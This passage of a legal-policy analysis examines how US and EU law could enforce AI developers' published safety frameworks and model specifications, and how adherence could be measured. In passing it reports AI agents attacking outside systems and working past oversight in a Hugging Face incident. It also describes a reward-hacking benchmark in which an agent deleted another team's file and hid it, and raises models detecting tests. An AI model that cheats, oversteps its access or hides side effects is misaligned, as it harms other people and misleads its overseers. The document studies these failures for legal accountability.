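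The good-faith exemption would probably protect OpenAI's statement that the model had completed its full testing and governance process, if OpenAI read the framework this way before the dispute began. Emails and meeting notes from before the release would be the best evidence of that. The duty to comply is a harder question, because a judge would have to decide what the ambiguous text requires. There is a good argument for reading it against OpenAI, which wrote it and could have made it clearer. The explanation in the safety report doesn't fully solve the problem, because SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and a "clarification" that removes a safeguard looks a lot like a change.

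OpenAI's belief about the model's autonomy also needs support. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents kept working for more than two days, involved later models, so it doesn't show that the Midas Project was right in February. California is not known to have brought a case over the allegation.

SB 53 also seems to fit the Hugging Face incident fairly well, because a developer's framework has to address risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Yet the caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute. The state has not explained this choice. One plausible reason is that the Unfair Competition Law covers everything OpenAI told the public about its testing, not just statements about catastrophic risk, and has no general good-faith exemption. Another is that it may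 produce a larger penalty, since 1,000 violations could cost $2.5 million, whereas a single false statement about a framework would cost at most $1 million under SB 53. The attorney general can apparently still add a claim under SB 53 later.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 because the state agreed to rework it along the same lines. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and lets the attorney general sue over false statements. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators first passed. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not cover what OpenAI said before the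 Hugging Face attack. It might cover a false statement that a company leaves on its website after the act takes effect.

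## How EU consumer law treats a broken commitment

Unlike Section 5, EU law has a specific rule about companies that break their own published codes. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the business has told them that the code binds it. No court appears to have applied this provision to an AI company's behavior rules. It probably doesn't cover most of them, but the directive's general ban on misleading statements is much broader.

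Each of the 27 member states has national legislation that puts the UCPD into effect, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decides what the directive means. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, confirms that the rules apply to any business that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere.

### Which statements and readers count

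The directive regulates commercial practices, which include any statement or omission by a business "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply" of a product to consumers. Its preamble excludes communications that mainly serve another purpose, such as annual reports for investors. Anthropic could therefore argue that it publishes its constitution to train Claude and to explain its thinking to researchers, not to sell subscriptions. Each link to the constitution from a product page or help article weakens that argument.

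The UCPD protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside any trade or profession, so a developer who licenses a model for business use can't rely on it. A separate EU directive does ban advertising that misleads businesses. The FTC protects consumers and businesses under the same law.

Judges assess a statement from the perspective of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Because this consumer is hypothetical, a court can decide how they would react without commissioning a survey. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions. The test is still slightly harder to meet than the American one, because European judges consider how the typical consumer would react, while the FTC can win if a claim misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

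If a business directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. The benchmark also shifts to the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the business could have foreseen the effect. A company that sells companion chatbots could reasonably be expected to foresee that some lonely people and teenagers will take its promises more literally than other customers do.

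### False statements and the decisions they affect

Under Article 6(1), a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement in it is correct. The deception must concern a listed subject. The list suits AI documents well because it includes a product's risks, the results to expect from using it, the results of tests on it, and the extent of the business's commitments. A system card that overstated a test result would be covered. So would a card that reported how often a model refuses dangerous requests in English but left out a much lower rate in Italian, if the overall impression was that the model was equally safe in both.

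Good faith is no defense to a claim that a business misled consumers. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had told customers that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had guaranteed this in their contracts but broke the guarantee without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that false information can be misleading under Article 6(1) even if the business took all the care expected of it. Likewise, an AI company that gave consumers false information about its model would not be excused because it sincerely believed its training had worked.

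The court went further in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company gave a subscriber the wrong end date for his billing period. He timed his cancellation accordingly and paid two providers for the same few days. The court held that giving him the wrong date was a commercial practice even though it affected only one person, and that it didn't matter whether he could have found the right date himself.

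*UPC* matters for chatbots because customers often ask them how the service works. Under its reasoning, a single false answer could be misleading even if the company had published no rule on the subject, provided the answer also affected a decision such as whether to keep paying. ChatGPT's alleged assurance to Joshua Enneking that it would alert the authorities could be such an answer. OpenAI would reply that a chatbot's output is the product itself, not a company statement about it. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on that point. The reply seems weak for answers about the service, since a customer who got the same false answer from a human support agent could complain.

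The last element of Article 6(1), which serves the same function as materiality in US law, is that the practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. The Court of Justice interprets the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a discounted laptop that was not in stock, the Court held that the term includes the decision to enter the shop.

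The definition of a transactional decision is harder to apply to free chatbots, because their users don't buy anything. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and treats this as a clarification of how the law has developed, not a new rule. If that is right, a person who keeps talking to a chatbot because it claims to be human has taken such a decision. It is harder to argue that the definition covers someone who tells the chatbot a secret because of the same false belief, but would have kept using it anyway.

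Under Article 7, a business misleads consumers if it omits or hides information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, or provides it unclearly or too late. A company that publishes a rule, finds in its own tests that the model often breaks it, and says nothing would risk violating this article. Customers could also cite Article 7 if the company defends itself by pointing to caveats in its document, because a caveat in the overview of a long English text is a poor way to inform some consumers, such as a Portuguese teenager.

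### When a broken code of conduct misleads

Article 6(2)(b) applies only if the business has undertaken to follow a code of conduct and indicated in a commercial practice that the code binds it. The broken commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and breaking it must be likely to affect a transactional decision. In *Bankia* (2018), the Court of Justice confirmed that EU countries don't have to penalize a company merely because it joined a code and then broke it.

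American judges drew a similar line when they dismissed the claim over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code because the code was aspirational. The European wording is better for customers because it has the judge assess the particular commitment rather than the character of the whole document. One sentence in a constitution could therefore be enforceable even if the rest of the document states ideals.

It is doubtful, though, that a company's own model specification is a code of conduct. The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound", but the Model Spec mostly defines the behavior of a model. The plural "traders" also suggests rules that several businesses share, and the preamble describes codes as a way to apply the directive's principles in particular economic fields. Legal scholar Charlotte Pavillon's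 study of codes and the UCPD likewise deals with codes that regulate trade with consumers.

A company's rules for itself could arguably count as a code of conduct. The directive says that a single trader can be a "code owner", meaning the body that writes a code or monitors compliance with it, so a code need not come from a trade association. But that wording may be meant for a trader that writes a code for its suppliers or franchisees. A safety framework is more likely to qualify than a specification, because it consists largely of rules for the company's conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could qualify if a court accepted that one company can make a code for itself alone.

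Two European disputes about factory conditions raised a similar question. In 2010 a consumer association in Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl, which had advertised fair working conditions and its membership in an industry initiative with a code for suppliers. Lidl withdrew the claims and the case ended without a judgment. In 2019 a French judge placed Samsung's French subsidiary under formal investigation for misleading commercial practices, after campaigners complained that conditions in Asian factories contradicted the ethical commitments on its website. An appeals court later annulled the judge's decision because the groups had lacked standing. The Samsung case is the closer match for AI companies, since it concerned a company's own commitments. One judge took seriously the theory that breaking such commitments can be a misleading commercial practice, but no court ruled on whether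 it was right.

### Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a much better fit. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both signed.

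The code probably meets the UCPD's definition of a code of conduct, although a company could object that it isn't voluntary in the way the definition requires, because the AI Act already imposes the duties behind it. A developer can comply with the Act by other means, in which case the code's particular measures don't bind it. The definition also excludes only rules that a *member state* imposes, and the AI Act is EU legislation.

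Individual measures would still have to be firm and verifiable. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office meet both requirements. For example, signatories must make a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Measures that call for "appropriate" mitigation are much harder to verify.

The company must also have told consumers that it follows the code. A statement in an app or on a subscription page would be enough, but being on the Commission's list of signatories may not be. Even then, few people are likely to choose a chatbot because its maker reports incidents on time. Business customers might, but the UCPD doesn't protect them.

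In practice the AI Office is better placed to act than a consumer authority, because it can enforce the duties in the AI Act without showing that anyone read a promise. It can seek fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October 2026 it asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of their models, after agents from both companies attacked outside systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request.

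Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted this in principle but said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported on December 4 that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. A finding that either company had broken the Act would not by itself prove that it had misled consumers, but the evidence could be useful in a later consumer case.

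Even if neither a specification nor the code of practice counts as a code of conduct, Article 6(1) still applies. It covers false information about "the extent of the trader's commitments", whether or not those commitments are part of a code. Article 6(2) adds to this general rule rather than limiting it, because it says a practice shall "also" be misleading in the cases it lists. That wording weighs against the argument a company might make that this reading leaves the stricter conditions of Article 6(2)(b) pointless. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity could therefore support a claim in Europe whether or not a court treats the Model Spec as a code.

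### Claims that are always unfair

Annex I of the UCPD, *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, regardless of how the average consumer would react. The first entry bans a business from claiming to have signed a code of conduct when it has not. Others ban displaying a trust mark without authorization, falsely claiming that a public or other body has endorsed a code, and falsely claiming that such a body has approved a product.

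These entries would cover some simple lies about AI governance. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, so it would break the first rule if it told users it had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so claiming to have signed "the EU code" would be risky. A developer would also break the rules if it said a government institute had approved its model when the institute had only tested it.

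But the list doesn't cover a company that signed a code and then broke it. That case falls under Article 6 and its conditions, so falsely claiming to have signed a code is easier to punish than signing one and ignoring it.

### Who has to prove what

Article 12 is probably the most useful part of the UCPD for anyone challenging a claim about a model's behavior. It lets courts and authorities require a business to provide evidence that a factual claim is accurate, and treat the claim as inaccurate if that evidence is missing or inadequate.

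Suppose a consumer association sues over the statement that a chatbot "will not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks". The association has a dozen screenshots but no access to the company's tests, which might not be enough in an ordinary civil case. Under Article 12, the judge could order the company to show its test results, and the company could lose for lack of them.

Before demanding evidence, the judge has to consider whether the demand is appropriate given both sides' legitimate interests, and a developer would say that its prompts and test questions are trade secrets. Article 12 covers only factual claims, so a statement like "we aim for honesty" requires much less evidence. Outside Article 12, national law decides who bears the burden of proof.

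The American doctrine of substantiation looks similar, but it concerns the evidence a company had when it made the claim, whereas Article 12 is about whether the claim is accurate. A company that tested its model only after publishing a rule, and then proved that the model had followed it all along, could therefore satisfy a European court but not the FTC. (If it had also said that it tested the model first, that statement would be false in both places.)

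### Injunctions, fines and group actions

A European court or authority can order a business to stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intent or negligence. EU countries must provide a fast procedure for this, and they can let courts require a corrective statement. A company that had overstated its testing might have to say so on its website.

The directive lets each country choose who may start a case. Many leave it to public authorities, as Italy largely does. Germany relies heavily on lawsuits by consumer associations and competitors, so a rival developer could in principle sue there over a false claim in OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents. Competitors have the money and expertise to test each other's models, although they may hesitate to sue for fear of being sued in return.

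A company can be fined for a first violation. Each country sets its own maximum for domestic cases, and Italy's is €10 million. When national authorities act together on a practice that affects several countries, the maximum must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in those countries, or €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a developer with €2 billion of turnover in those countries, the maximum would be at least €80 million. A 2019 amendment to the UCPD also requires countries to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

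Collective redress matters because each subscriber's loss is small. The Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) requires every member state to let approved nonprofit groups sue on consumers' behalf for injunctions and money. It covers breaches of the UCPD and the AI Act. A group doesn't have to prove individual losses to get an injunction. It can also ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, which helps when the company holds the test results. Member states differ on whether consumers must sign up for a claim or are included unless they opt out, and this affects how much a company stands to lose.

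### When a public statement becomes part of the bargain

Under EU contract law, a consumer can bring a claim without proving deception. The Digital Content Directive (2019/770) applies when a consumer pays for a digital service, and usually also when the consumer provides personal data instead of paying. The service must have the qualities that are normal for its type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. A court deciding what the consumer can expect must consider public statements by the seller or by businesses earlier in the supply chain, particularly in advertising.

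A customer therefore doesn't have to show that a model specification was part of the contract, or that they had read it. The seller is bound by a public statement unless it proves that it could not reasonably have known of the statement, that somebody corrected it before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made, or that it could not have influenced the decision to buy. In California, by contrast, a private plaintiff has to prove reliance. A seller can feasibly rule out any influence from a sentence on page 30 of a safety framework, but would find this difficult for a rule announced in the press.

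Hedges are also less useful under this directive. A service can fall short of what a consumer could otherwise expect only if the seller specifically told the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. OpenAI's general caveat about its production models clearly doesn't meet this requirement. OpenAI could still argue that the caveat lowers what a consumer can reasonably expect in the first place, and a court might agree for minor rules.

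The reference to earlier links in the chain matters for the many apps built on other companies' models. If an app sells access to Claude, Anthropic's public statements help determine what the app's customers can expect. Those customers would claim against the app's seller, which may then have to recover its losses from Anthropic.

The remedies are modest. The company must first bring the service into line with what the customer could expect, and if it can't or won't, the customer can get a price reduction or cancel. Retraining a model for one subscriber is unrealistic, so most cases would end in a partial refund or a cancellation. During a subscription, the company must prove that the service met that standard when the problem appeared.

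The directive also lets a seller change a service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the customer, they can generally cancel within 30 days. A company that loosened its protections for teenagers during a customer's subscription might trigger this right even if it had updated its specification first.

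### Italy's chatbot cases

Italy has gone furthest in applying unfair-practices law to chatbots. In June 2025 the AGCM, its competition and consumer protection authority, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce inaccurate or invented answers. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*, the case concerns Articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which implement the UCPD's rules on unfair practices, misleading actions and misleading omissions.

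DeepSeek offered commitments, and the authority made them binding and closed the case, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported on January 5. In April the authority announced the outcome along with those of two similar cases, against France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI. It closed all three without finding an infringement, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that none of the companies paid a fine.

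Users in Italy now see a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and get clearer information before they register or pay. NOVA AI has to explain that it only provides a single interface to several other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. DeepSeek agreed to translate its terms of service, which had been available only in English, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies have 120 days to comply before they risk fines.

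These cases concern failure to disclose a known weakness rather than a broken promise, so they are only indirect precedent for behavior commitments. The authority did not consider a warning in English in the terms of service sufficient. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to rely on a caveat about its model's behavior should put it in the chat window, in the user's language.

DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, which the authority recognized nobody can yet prevent entirely. GALA thinks the authority particularly valued this commitment. This process promise is binding, and Italy can fine DeepSeek for breaking it without showing that any consumer relied on it. The promise is vague, unless the full text says how much DeepSeek must spend or how much it must reduce hallucinations.

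The authority opened another case in November 2026 against Use AI, which sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one subscription. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports concerns about how the company informed customers about usage limits, the risk of hallucinations and the conversion of free trials into monthly subscriptions. The authority also alleges that Use AI failed to tell customers about their 14-day right to withdraw and made that right difficult to use. The company had 30 days to supply documents, and the case is due to end within 270 days. Most of the case is ordinary subscription law, and the inclusion of the hallucination warning suggests that the authority now treats it as a standard duty for anyone who sells a chatbot.

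### Environmental promises as a model

The EU already regulates environmental promises more strictly than other corporate promises under Directive 2024/825, which amended the UCPD and has applied since September 27, 2026. A company that advertises a future environmental goal, such as carbon neutrality by 2040, must now back it with clear and verifiable public commitments in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must include measurable targets with dates and cover matters such as the resources allocated to it. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the company must make the findings available to consumers. Advertising the goal without this support counts as misleading if it is likely to affect a consumer's transactional decision.

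A rule like the one for environmental goals would suit some AI promises well, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for research on controlling highly capable AI. OpenAI would have had to publish a schedule for providing the computing power and have an outside expert check it. If Florida is right that OpenAI fell far short of the pledge, the expert's first report, rather than a magazine investigation, would have revealed the shortfall.

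The rule fits a model specification less well. Most of a specification describes how a model should behave now, and a company may replace the model within months, long before a multi-year plan ends. Companies and auditors have established methods for measuring carbon emissions but no equally accepted way to measure whether a model is honest. A law that required verification could therefore produce reports that look reassuring but can't be compared with each other. Lawmakers could start with process promises about spending, staffing and testing, which an accountant can check.

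Two other rules in the 2024 directive might transfer to AI. The first bans general claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless the business can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance. A parallel ban on calling an AI model "safe" or "responsible" without proof would remove the puffery defense for the words that are hardest to challenge today, but it would need an official standard for what counts as safe, which does not exist. The second bans sustainability labels that do not come from a public authority or a certification scheme. Lawmakers could copy this ban sooner, before AI safety badges become common.

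None of this applies to AI claims yet, and the next major reform would not change that. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would repeal the UCPD and move its contents into a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. The Commission says the act keeps the existing provisions on misleading actions and omissions and the blacklist. It adds subjects such as manipulative interfaces, influencer marketing and addictive design, but not promises about how an AI model will behave. Sibony and colleagues do list AI agents among the matters that still need careful study.

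The larger change would be in enforcement. The Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It could also add to the blacklist's section on deceptive design without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues want that power to cover the whole blacklist. If the EU agreed, the Commission could ban false claims about AI testing outright, without having to show that the average consumer cared. Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so it probably won't affect any company before 2028.

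### The same rule in Europe and the United States

Take again the rule against denying being an AI, and the chatbot that claims to be human in 80 of 1,000 ordinary test conversations.

The company would probably lose in both the EU and the United States. An average European consumer and a reasonable American one would both expect "will not" to mean more than 92 percent compliance, and a person who believes a chatbot is human may keep using or paying for it. The FTC generally could not collect a fine for a first violation. An Italian regulator could demand the company's test results, treat the claim as inaccurate if they were inadequate, and impose a fine at once. An American state could do that too, and if a court counted penalties per violation, the total might exceed Italy's €10 million limit.

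A paying customer would have a stronger claim in Europe. A subscriber in Milan could ask the company to make the service match the published rule and, if it couldn't, to give a partial refund. The company would have to prove that the rule could not have influenced the purchase. A subscriber in Los Angeles would have to show reliance and a loss, and would probably face an arbitration clause, which EU law makes much harder to enforce against consumers.

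If the chatbot instead answers honestly 99.99 percent of the time, the company should usually win a claim based on the published rule in both systems, because a circumspect reader knows that software occasionally fails. But under *UPC*, a European customer could still argue that the false answer itself is misleading information about the nature of the service, and the company couldn't defend itself by pointing out how few people received it. It is uncertain whether courts will extend a case about a billing error this far. A regulator probably wouldn't spend much effort on one such answer unless the person who received it had come to serious harm.

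A secret exemption for a dating service is an easy case everywhere. In Europe, the dating service itself would also risk breaching the blacklist, which bans businesses from falsely presenting themselves as consumers. A dating service arguably does this when its chatbot poses as another member.

On this rule, European customers also depend less on the promise, because the AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. A company would have to do much of what the rule describes even if it had never published it. Since September 2026, the blacklist has also prohibited businesses from presenting a legal requirement for all products of a given type as a distinctive feature of their own. So a company that advertised in Europe that its chatbot, unlike others, tells people it is an AI could break the law even if the chatbot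 does tell them.

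## What independent verification would have to show

A case over an outcome promise usually depends on how often the chatbot breaks it. A screenshot of a chatbot claiming to be human proves to the FTC or a judge in Milan only that this can happen, so somebody has to measure the rate. Measurement costs little by the standards of litigation, but the published rule is a sentence of ordinary English. The tester has to make several decisions to get a number from it, and the losing side will attack each one.

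### Turning a rule into a test

Take the rule from the earlier examples: "Our model will not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks."

The tester first establishes exactly which model is being tested, because a company can change the model behind a product's name overnight. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier audits suggesting that some providers serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. A useful record includes the model's version, the date, the system message, any tools or memory, and the setting that controls how random the answers are. It also includes the version of the rule being tested, since OpenAI retired some sections of the Model Spec in October 2026.

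Next, the tester defines what counts as sincerely asking whether the chatbot is human. A user who stops in the middle of a romantic chat to write "wait, are you real?" is probably sincere, while one who sets up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human is not. The tester should write the definition before seeing any results and report borderline cases separately. Otherwise, either side could shift the results in its favor by deciding afterwards who was sincere.

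The tester also has to define a pass carefully. A chatbot that says "I'm a real person" fails. "I'm Emma from customer support" doesn't explicitly deny being an AI, but most people would take it as a denial. A chatbot that changes the subject has followed the published rule because it hasn't denied anything, even if the user leaves believing it is human. Counting evasions as failures would test a stricter rule than the company published.

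The best sample would come at random from the company's conversation logs, because the promise concerns what happens to customers. Outsiders rarely have those logs and usually write their own questions, so their results describe how the chatbot handles those questions. The results better reflect real use if the tests include long conversations, several languages and apps that license the model, where a developer's system message may cause the denial.

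### How many conversations are enough

If a tester runs 3,000 relevant conversations and finds no denials, the failure rate could still be above zero. A chatbot that fails with probability *p* each time has a (1 − *p*)^3,000 chance of producing 3,000 clean results in a row. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so 0.1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 percent of such tests. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean trials.

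A bound of 0.1 percent sounds reassuring until someone multiplies it by the number of users.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 100 million relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 100 |

A chatbot that answers honestly 99.99 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a test of that size cannot reliably distinguish it from one that is always honest.

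When testing does find failures, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. The earlier example had 80 denials in 1,000 conversations, which gives a failure rate of 8 percent and a 95 percent interval of roughly 6.5 to 9.8 percent. A plaintiff would use the lower end to argue that the chatbot fails at least 6.5 percent of the time. A company that must support its own claim under the FTC's substantiation doctrine needs the upper end to be low. The 95 percent level is a scientific convention, not a legal standard. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a plaintiff can win with less certainty than a scientific journal would require.

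This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conversations the promise covers. A tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each has 3,000 results but only 30 wordings. For wordings the tester didn't think of, the relevant sample is closer to 30, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent. The bound is also higher for small groups of users. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations imitate teenagers talking to a companion character, finding no failures among them gives a bound of about 2 percent, twenty times the overall figure.

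### When the grader makes mistakes

Few testers can afford to have people read thousands of long conversations, so they usually have another AI model grade the answers. Graders make mistakes, and when violations are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the actual violations.

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rule in 1 percent of 10,000 conversations. The grader catches 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other conversations. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 violations and 297 of the 9,900 conversations that followed the rule. The tester reports 387 violations, or about 3.9 percent, nearly four times the true rate, and more than three-quarters of them are false positives.

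A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), which is 1 percent.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 2 percent, the same reported figure would imply a true rate of about 2.1 percent. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 3 percent to within half a point, people would have to label about 4,500 good answers by hand. It is often easier to have them read all 387 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the grader missed. A court would also find this easier to follow, and an expert would be in a much stronger position showing the judge 90 transcripts in which the chatbot claimed to be human than presenting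 a formula.

### Studies of adherence

Ahmed and colleagues describe *SpecEval* as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own published rules. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google chatbot. An AI model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all. A judge model then decided whether each of the tested models' answers complied.

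The main measure used a developer's own model as both test subject and judge. Anthropic's models scored 81.6 percent, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent. This design has some appeal for litigation, because a company would find it awkward to argue that its own model misread its rules. But the judge may share the blind spots of the model it evaluates. Averaging scores from all three companies' judges gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern.

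The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores do not estimate how often customers see a violation, and OpenAI's score does not mean it broke its promises a quarter of the time. They also set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which removes most of the variation between runs. Google's score is the least useful as evidence of deception, because Google wrote the Sparrow rules for a research chatbot, not for the Gemini models in the study. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

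Some of the responses marked as failures were good answers. One of OpenAI's rules told the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of training. When a prompt described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as noncompliant. The rule's wording supports that finding, but the violation is very unlikely to be material, because a jury would probably not punish a company whose chatbot helped someone perform CPR.

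Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where the rules themselves cause trouble. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving a balanced account. They gave these to twelve models and measured how far the answers diverged. Then they checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI models as graders. (Several of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, but they chose OpenAI's document because it was the only detailed specification then public.)

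In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models passed 76.1 percent of the time and all five failed 1.1 percent of the time. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, all five passed only 17.9 percent of the time and all five failed 5.1 percent. The researchers traced some of these shared failures to conflicts in the Spec. For example, models were supposed to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid information that could do harm, but they could not do both for some requests. A plaintiff could quote whichever rule the model broke. The company would answer that a reasonable reader expects a model to balance its rules, which seems right for most requests of this kind.

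Across 5,000 answers, pairs of graders reached the same verdict only 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of a rule, not carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader passed the answer because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

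The choice of voting rule matters as much as the choice of grader. On the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time if a majority of graders had to flag an answer for it to count as a failure, but 49.4 percent of the time if one grader was enough. Experts for the plaintiff and the company could therefore both use this data honestly and report failure rates that differ by a factor of about five.

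When graders disagree about what a rule means, more testing won't settle the question, because deception law depends on how consumers understand the words. A survey of consumers would be better evidence. The problem is probably smaller for the rule against denying being an AI, which is narrow enough that graders should agree on it far more often.

Companies also test their own models. OpenAI has a public suite of tests for the Model Spec. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its wider methods, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, along with the weaknesses of each. Because a company chooses the questions on its own test, a good score is fairly weak evidence in its favor, but a bad score is strong evidence against it because it shows both that the model failed and that the company knew.

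Most public safety data still comes from developers' own evaluations (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

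OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be an accident of the test. Small differences among the best models are harder to interpret because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. Consistent cheating in one scenario would be better evidence because it provides a reliable way to make the model misbehave, much like the workarounds in Snapchat's case.

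Gray Swan measures cheating by its own definition, not compliance with any company's rules. To use the results in a deception case, a plaintiff would have to match a scenario with a commitment. The deleted-file scenario might fit OpenAI's instruction that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, if a court took that instruction as a claim about how GPT behaves. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but a defendant would insist on seeing them before trial, and a judge would probably let the defendant's experts examine them under a confidentiality order.

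### When a model can tell it is being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognize an official emissions test from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

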